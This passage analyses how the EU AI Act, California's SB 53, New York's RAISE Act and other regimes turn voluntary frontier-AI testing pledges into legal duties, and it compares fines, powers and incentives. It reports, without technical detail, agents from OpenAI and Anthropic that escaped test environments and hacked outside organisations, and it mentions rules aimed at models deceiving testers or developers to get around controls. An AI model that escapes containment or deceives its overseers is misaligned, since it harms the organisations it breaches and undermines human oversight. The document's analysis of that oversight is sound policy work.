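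The EU AI Act applies to companies wherever they are headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Open-weight models are not exempt if they pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also says that the Act will not apply until 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the 2025 cutoff, so its late safety report on the model would not have broken the Act.

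### What providers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four extra duties of these providers:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, which is another name for red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
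- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The article doesn't list dangerous abilities, set a threshold or give a deadline for finishing tests. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, states that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first releasing it. Judges use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital doesn't create a duty by itself.

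Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission with comments from companies and civil society. The experts who led work on its Safety and Security chapter describe the code, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, whose duties are compulsory.

The code sets firmer rules on release than anything companies promised in Paris. Signatories must base "go/no-go decisions" about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). They still write their own criteria for what is acceptable, as they did after Seoul. Unlike then, they must send the AI Office their framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on it, so an official can dispute a limit set too high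 for any model to reach.

The code also sets fairly demanding standards for the quality of tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a requirement to draw out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art. These methods should make it hard for the model to deceive its testers and match what a likely attacker could do. A signatory that tested a model with poor tools and a short time limit could therefore fail to meet this requirement even if it ran every test on its list. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

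The code replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for the first report of an incident. These range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have therefore accepted that chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign.

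Meta and the others still have to comply with the Act if they offer such models in the EU. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying, which could create more legal work. Bertuzzi also wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does require the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

xAI's signature matters more than most. It weakened its published framework in August 2025, and the wording it chose there may satisfy its own board. But it now also has to satisfy the AI Office.

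### What the Commission can do to a company

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce risks, impose fines, and restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and it plans to use the new powers when those dialogues are not enough.

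The European Commission's power to test models is much stronger than any arrangement evaluators have negotiated for themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the company's own employees can reach. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see what the examiners are looking at. It can also appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any staff or resources shared with a provider, and contracts from at least the previous twelve months. An organisation like METR would probably have to explain its use of free credits from the companies it assesses.

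Companies do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. Under the same regulation, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. It can presumably do this to an unreleased model if the AI Office has learned enough about it in time.

In less urgent cases, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under the European Commission's *Article 93*. The law calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a company that refuses. It may talk to the company first, and if the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that voluntary commitment legally binding on the company without a new law. These powers would be of little use against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

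The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers often. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before those powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The duties and powers described here concern models, and they started on time even though the EU amended the Act in 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2027 or later.

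### How large a fine could be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
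| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Because of the fixed sum, the maximum fine is proportionally largest for small companies, although the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate. For a large company, 3 per cent is about eleven days' turnover. The maximum is an even smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing fast. If turnover rose from €5 billion last year to €20 billion this year, the maximum would be €150 million, or 0.75 per cent of this year's turnover. Such a company would probably worry more about an order to withdraw a model.

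The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a company that tested carefully and missed a danger might escape a fine. Breaches include neglecting the duty to test, giving the Commission incomplete or misleading information, and refusing it access to a model. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. If fined, it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, but each step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

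### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic may become the first companies to face these proceedings, because their agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

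Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests to providers of the most advanced models, but she did not name the providers. The requests concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one question is whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to the European Commission's page on its scientific panel, the panel also held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control.

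Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open in December or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law, and the Commission can close one without a fine.

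### Whether the Act covers tests that go wrong

The companies' best defence is probably an exemption for research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. The exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to a recital reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website.

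Both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can punish them. Several arguments point the other way:

- Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if nothing before release counted.
- Article 2(8) protects only work that comes before release. If a model involved was already on the market, the company can't easily rely on it.
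- The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real computers.

The last argument is the weakest because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Neither company meant to test its agents on Hugging Face or anyone else.

Under Apollo Research's proposed reading, the Act can apply as soon as a company puts a model to use, even if only its own staff use it, but would not cover training and experiments before that point. Claude Mythos Preview would then have come under the Act when Anthropic's engineers started working with it, weeks before the company published anything about it. It would still be unclear whether the Act covers a capability test that a company runs before anyone uses the model.

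The Act would be strange if it required companies to test models but did not apply to the tests. One possible explanation is that it requires a company to have good test results by the time it releases a model, while other laws, such as those against hacking, govern how the company behaves during the tests. On that reading, the Commission would have trouble fining a company just because an agent escaped. It would have a better case if it could use the escape to show that the company had assessed the risks of a released model badly. People familiar with the matter made a broader claim to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

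Timing could also complicate enforcement, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission could reply that the duties had applied since August 2025 and that only its power to fine was new. The Court of Justice may have to settle both questions, which could take years.

### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous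 year. Smaller developers of such models must publish basic facts about each model and report critical incidents.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarise it that way. It does not specify any test that developers must run before release, but it does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

| Subject | What a large developer must do | What it decides for itself |
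|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write one, publish it, follow it and review it every year | Most of the content |
| Dangerous capabilities | Describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk | Which tests to run and where the thresholds are |
| Release | Describe how it reviews test results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Whether any result would stop a release |
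| Outside evaluators | Describe how it uses them, and report how far they took part | How much to use them |
| New models | Publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, no later than release | How much detail to give |
| Internal use | Send the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months | How to assess the risk |

If a company writes in its framework that it will test every new model's hacking ability with the safeguards switched off, it breaks the law by releasing a model without that test. A company that writes only that it may run the test can skip it without breaking the law. The outcome is less clear for a company whose framework contains no tests at all. The company has to describe how it assesses its thresholds, so a court might well find that such a framework doesn't comply.

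A company can also change its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 was already in force but gave California no way to prevent the change.

Under SB 53, lapses like xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 and Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the models were above the computing limit. A developer would be unlikely to avoid the reporting requirement by calling an early release a public trial, because SB 53 counts making a model available to others as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

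The California Legislature's analysis names the Office of Emergency Services as the recipient of incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident also occurs if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The summer's break-ins may not have met any part of the definition.

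"Catastrophic risk" is defined just as narrowly. It means a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control. If a model helped a thousand criminals cause $2 million of damage each, the total would be $2 billion, but it might not count because the damage came from separate incidents.

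Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 per cent. The state can't inspect a model or stop its release, but it can punish a company for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an overconfident system card carries a legal risk as well as a reputational one.

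SB 53 is clearer than the EU's law on two points. It explicitly covers risks from internal use, while lawyers in Europe still disagree about whether the EU's law does. It also protects employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The United States is absent from the Paris Call, and this protection fills the resulting gap for some engineers in San Francisco.

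### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law closely follows California's and no longer contains the ban.

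New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment changed the definition of a large developer to one based on revenue instead of computing. A heavily funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a very large model and avoid most of the duties, as it could in California.

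Like California, New York will require companies to publish their own testing plans and follow them. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bigger difference may be that a financial regulator will read the reports. According to Davis Polk, New York is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and the office will share enforcement with the attorney general. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to asking companies for documents they would prefer to keep private.

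### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life if training it took at least 10²⁶ operations and some further conditions are met. They must also have a way of monitoring and responding to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law does not list the tests companies must run or require an official to approve a release.

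South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and it applies mainly to ignoring a government order or failing to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The computing threshold is high enough that the duty may cover few Korean models.

China's rules come closest to a compulsory test with set pass marks. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion. Under a national standard for testing the model, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The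 standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it when they need the regulator's agreement.

The questions are mostly about content, such as political subversion, discrimination, false information and privacy. A pass mark of 90 per cent may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would be far too low for instructions on making a pathogen. The 2023 rules also leave out models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they do little about internal use. China has shown that a government can make companies pass a test before release, but its test is not evidence that anyone has designed a good one for catastrophic risks.

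### Investigations and bills in Washington

No US federal law requires frontier developers to test their models, and the hacking tests under President Trump's June executive order are voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

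Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models. The FTC can punish a company for misleading customers about its testing, but it would be much harder to use that power against a company that truthfully disclosed it had done no testing.

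Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
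| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

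The MONITOR Act would change the most about release, because developers would have to wait for approval. Under the EU's law, a developer can release a model unless the Commission stops it. The SAFE AI Act would also cover a company's internal use of a model before release, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### The pledges and the laws side by side

SB 53 is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the EU's law. Under both SB 53 and the Seoul commitments, a company writes and publishes its own framework, and SB 53 mainly adds a penalty for ignoring it. Of the four texts below, only the EU's law lets an outside body examine a model against the company's wishes or keep it off the market. None of the four sets a common risk threshold.

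| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies promise to assess risks before release | No clear promise to test before release | Compulsory evaluation and red-teaming, with details in the code of practice | Compulsory only where the company's own framework promises it |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own and promises to stop in the extreme case | None | None in the Act; under the code, each company sets its own and the AI Office can dispute them | Each company describes its own |
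| Outside evaluation | Companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part | Support "where appropriate" | Expected under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test a model or appoint experts | Companies disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Incident reports | No specific promise | Plans for rapid alerts, with no deadline | To the AI Office without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | To the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
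| Power to block a release | None; the company decides | None; developers promise to be able to shut down models they control | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and act urgently before formal proceedings | None |
| Penalty | None | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

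## What changes when a pledge becomes a legal duty

A company that keeps its promise to test may lose business to a competitor that breaks the same promise. A legal duty can remove that disadvantage, but only if the authorities are likely to catch the competitor.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models. Each can test its model thoroughly, or skip the tests and release it sooner. The table shows their profits in invented units, with Company A's first.

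| | Company B tests | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| Company A skips | 10, 3 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to test a model before release or skip testing. If B tests, A earns 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If B skips, A earns 4 by skipping and 3 by testing. Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and earn 4, although both would earn 8 if they tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, so each company still gains by breaking it and has reason to expect the other to do the same.

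Suppose lawmakers introduce a penalty of 3 for skipping testing. A company would weigh the expected penalty, which is 3 multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Profit from skipping if the other tests (testing earns 8) | Profit from skipping if the other skips (testing earns 3) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 | Both test |
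| 50% | 1.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | One tests, one skips |
| 30% | 0.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | Both skip |

A penalty that works well when the chance of detection is 80 per cent does nothing when it is 30 per cent. Testing is the better choice, whatever the other company does, only if the expected penalty exceeds 2, the most a company can gain by skipping the tests. At 30 per cent detection, the penalty would have to be above about 6.7. Lawmakers can therefore raise the fine or hire more inspectors, who may also find a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

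California and the EU seem to have opposite weaknesses in enforcement. California's fines are so small for a large developer that they would do little to deter it even if every violation were detected. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, but the AI Office has few people to find violations.

The game leaves out several things that could make companies test without a law. A hospital or bank might refuse to buy an untested model, and if the company lost more than 2 units as a result, it would do better to test. Reputation works similarly. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) makes this argument about the Dumfries House Principles, which carry no penalties but give journalists and regulators something to quote back at the companies that welcomed them.

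Companies also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose two companies each test until the other skips testing, and then never test again. A company that skips gains 2 extra units now but loses 4 in every later round. Testing is the better choice as long as the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before, which most businesses would. But a company may not care about later rounds if it thinks that whoever gets ahead now will stay ahead permanently. The arrangement also fails if companies can't see whether their competitors really tested, so detection matters even without a law.

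The table's largest omission is the public's losses. Two companies could both be content with a level of testing that leaves everyone else at considerable risk. Tests also vary in thoroughness, and a company that must test may run the cheapest one that meets the requirement.

### How a promise gains legal force

A company's promise can acquire legal consequences long before a legislature passes a law about AI testing.

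In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers, including about its own promises. In its best-known case of this kind, the agency alleged that Facebook had told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting a binding order on privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive promise of this sort, which is partly why the fine came seven years after the order.

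Securities law gives investors similar protection. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and a materially false claim in such a filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties. The same claim in a blog post before the company went public would have carried less legal risk.

Deception law depends on what a company has said, so a company can reduce its exposure by saying less. A lawyer might well recommend changing "will" to "may", as xAI did in several parts of its framework.

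**Contracts.** A customer can write a developer's promise into a contract and sue or cancel if the developer breaks it. Governments can do this on a large scale because they buy so much. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in new contracts for language models. A developer that violates the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. An agency could require tests for dangerous capabilities in the same way, but the clause would influence only developers that want government business, and members of the public would have no right to enforce it.

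In a negligence case, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at what similar companies do. If most leading developers test their models for hacking ability before release, a developer that didn't would have to explain why. The Seoul commitments could help show what the industry itself considers reasonable, though no court seems to have used them this way yet.

Following common practice doesn't always protect a company from liability. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, but few other tugs had them at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, still held the owners responsible, writing that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". By the same reasoning, a court could find that the whole AI industry tests too little.

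**Codes of practice.** Some laws reward a company for following a voluntary code. For example, signatories to the EU's code for general-purpose models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Experts can update the details of a code without a new law, but whoever writes the code gains a great deal of influence.

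California copied a pledge into statute when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks like those companies had promised in Seoul. The Biden administration hoped to do something similar with its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). When it announced them, it said it intended to pursue bipartisan legislation, but Congress still hasn't passed any.

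Companies sometimes ask for legal duties themselves. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would copy recent and pending state laws, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". A developer that already complies with those laws would have little to lose from such a framework.

A law that copies a vague pledge will also be vague. Researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments often disagreed about whether a company had kept them. Judges would face the same disputes, and fines would depend on how they ruled.

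### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The essay notes that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers.

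The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how quickly a pledge can follow events. Companies disclosed break-ins by their models over the summer, and on 29 September six of them signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
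2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is more specific about internal supervision than the Paris Call, but it creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

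Pledges also let companies change their tests as they learn. A law that required every model to take ExploitBench would have been out of date within months, because Astra already gets a perfect score on the original version. Under a pledge, a company can replace a test that has become too easy the next day. Lawmakers can get some of this flexibility by putting the details in a code, as the EU did, so the need for flexibility is a stronger argument against writing specific tests into statutes than against having statutes.

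A pledge's reach across borders is harder for a law to match. The Seoul signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and no legislature could have bound all of them. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report published before that summit, called the commitments "an important step forward" but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

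Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure leads others to copy it. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

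This is a plausible way for good practices to spread, and safety frameworks did spread after Anthropic published the first one. But the evidence about recruits comes from the person who hired them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warns in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts people. He further objects that a company leading this race is at the same time pushing everyone to build more powerful models. Amodei acknowledges that tension.

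Anthropic's recent conduct supports both sides. Without any law requiring it, the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But in the same essay, Amodei suggests that the law might impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. A company that expects to lose ground by waiting alone would probably choose a shorter wait than it would accept if every company had to wait, though the difference may have other causes.

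### The case for binding duties

The main argument for a law is that it applies to competitors too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter doesn't call for compulsory testing, but it describes the same pressure as in the two-company game.

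Amodei, one of the signatories, makes a similar argument about safety rules in general. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the November essay's warning that it takes only "the defection of one company to put the public at risk". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the essay's conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

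Amodei's proposals go well beyond anything in the Paris Call, and Anthropic already does a voluntary version of some of them.

| Amodei's proposed duty | What Anthropic does without it |
|---|---|
| Assess risks whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally; disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports and has disclosed several incidents |
| Submit models to testing by government agencies or organisations they license | Invites evaluators of its own choosing |
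| Give embedded evaluators roughly the access employees have | Has begun doing so with METR |
| Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next, perhaps 60 to 90 days | Waits 14 days |
| Follow rules on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has delayed training its next model |

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a clear administrative process so that officials can't make these decisions secretly or arbitrarily. That safeguard would matter a lot, because a government could use this power to punish a company it disliked. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that it is neither feasible nor desirable.

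OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day as the essay, VandeHei and Allen report. They argued for shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, and said companies should have to prove their safeguards before going beyond the next limit. Governments planned something similar in Seoul but never delivered it.

Another argument for law is that companies can rewrite a pledge when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years. But some legal duties have lasted less time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. A statute is harder to undo because legislators have to vote to repeal it, though New York's lawmakers removed the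 RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases before the act took effect.

A law can also force a developer to hand over evidence. METR could see and publish only what Anthropic allowed. A regulator with the power to demand documents wouldn't need the company's permission to read them, and it could share the sensitive parts with other qualified people. This seems to be the strongest advantage of a legal duty over a pledge, because it makes violations more likely to be detected, and the penalty depends on detection.

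Thesis9 reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens. Russell cited recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine encryption. People can reasonably disagree about the size of those dangers and still agree that the company causing them shouldn't be the only one to judge them.

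### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Here it means that large companies support rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use.

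If compliance cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 per cent. Sacks is right that such a rule would be very hard on the smaller company. Whether the rule would cover that company depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

Sacks had made a more precise version of this objection in October, about a bill he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

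A fixed limit on training compute would eventually cover many companies that are nowhere near the frontier. If chips doubled in speed every two years, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in six years. Lawmakers could regularly raise the limit or exempt companies with little revenue, but under either approach a small company could still publish a dangerous open-weight model.

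Some supporters of regulation share part of Sacks's suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks President Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

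A rule can benefit both a company and the public, so Anthropic's interest in the plan doesn't settle whether the plan is sound. That interest is a good reason to have other people write the details, particularly the threshold and the list of approved evaluators. Amodei's position on state law counts somewhat against the charge of regulatory capture. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and says that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from state laws and lawsuits would probably ask for the opposite.

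Sacks's alternative is for worried companies to slow down voluntarily and for product liability to restrain the rest. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the worried companies to stop seeking an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel". Competition law is a serious difficulty for voluntary pacing, because an agreement between competitors to release products more slowly could be illegal. This is also an argument for a statute, since companies that follow the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

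Liability can work in the two-company game, but it fails in the worst cases, when the losses exceed what the company can pay. Suppose skipping the tests leads to a disaster one time in 40, and the victims lose 100 units. The company's expected cost is 2.5 units, which is enough to make it test. If the company has only 40 units in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost falls to 1 unit. It will then skip the tests, even though the victims' losses would be just as large.

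Europe is combining liability with regulation. From 9 December 2026, EU countries will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, though victims will still have to show that it was defective and caused the harm. The AI Act's duties will continue to apply. Amodei also wants both, which seems right for catastrophic risks given the arithmetic above, though liability alone may well be enough for smaller harms.

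### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

Other industries have tried promises like those made in Seoul. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with the Responsible Care programme, which began in Canada and reached the United States in 1988. Members of the main American trade association had to accept codes on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. In the early years, no outside body checked whether companies followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that didn't.

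In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used public data on toxic releases to compare the programme's members with other chemical companies, adjusting for differences such as size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in the same type of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that it is difficult to make self-regulation work without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

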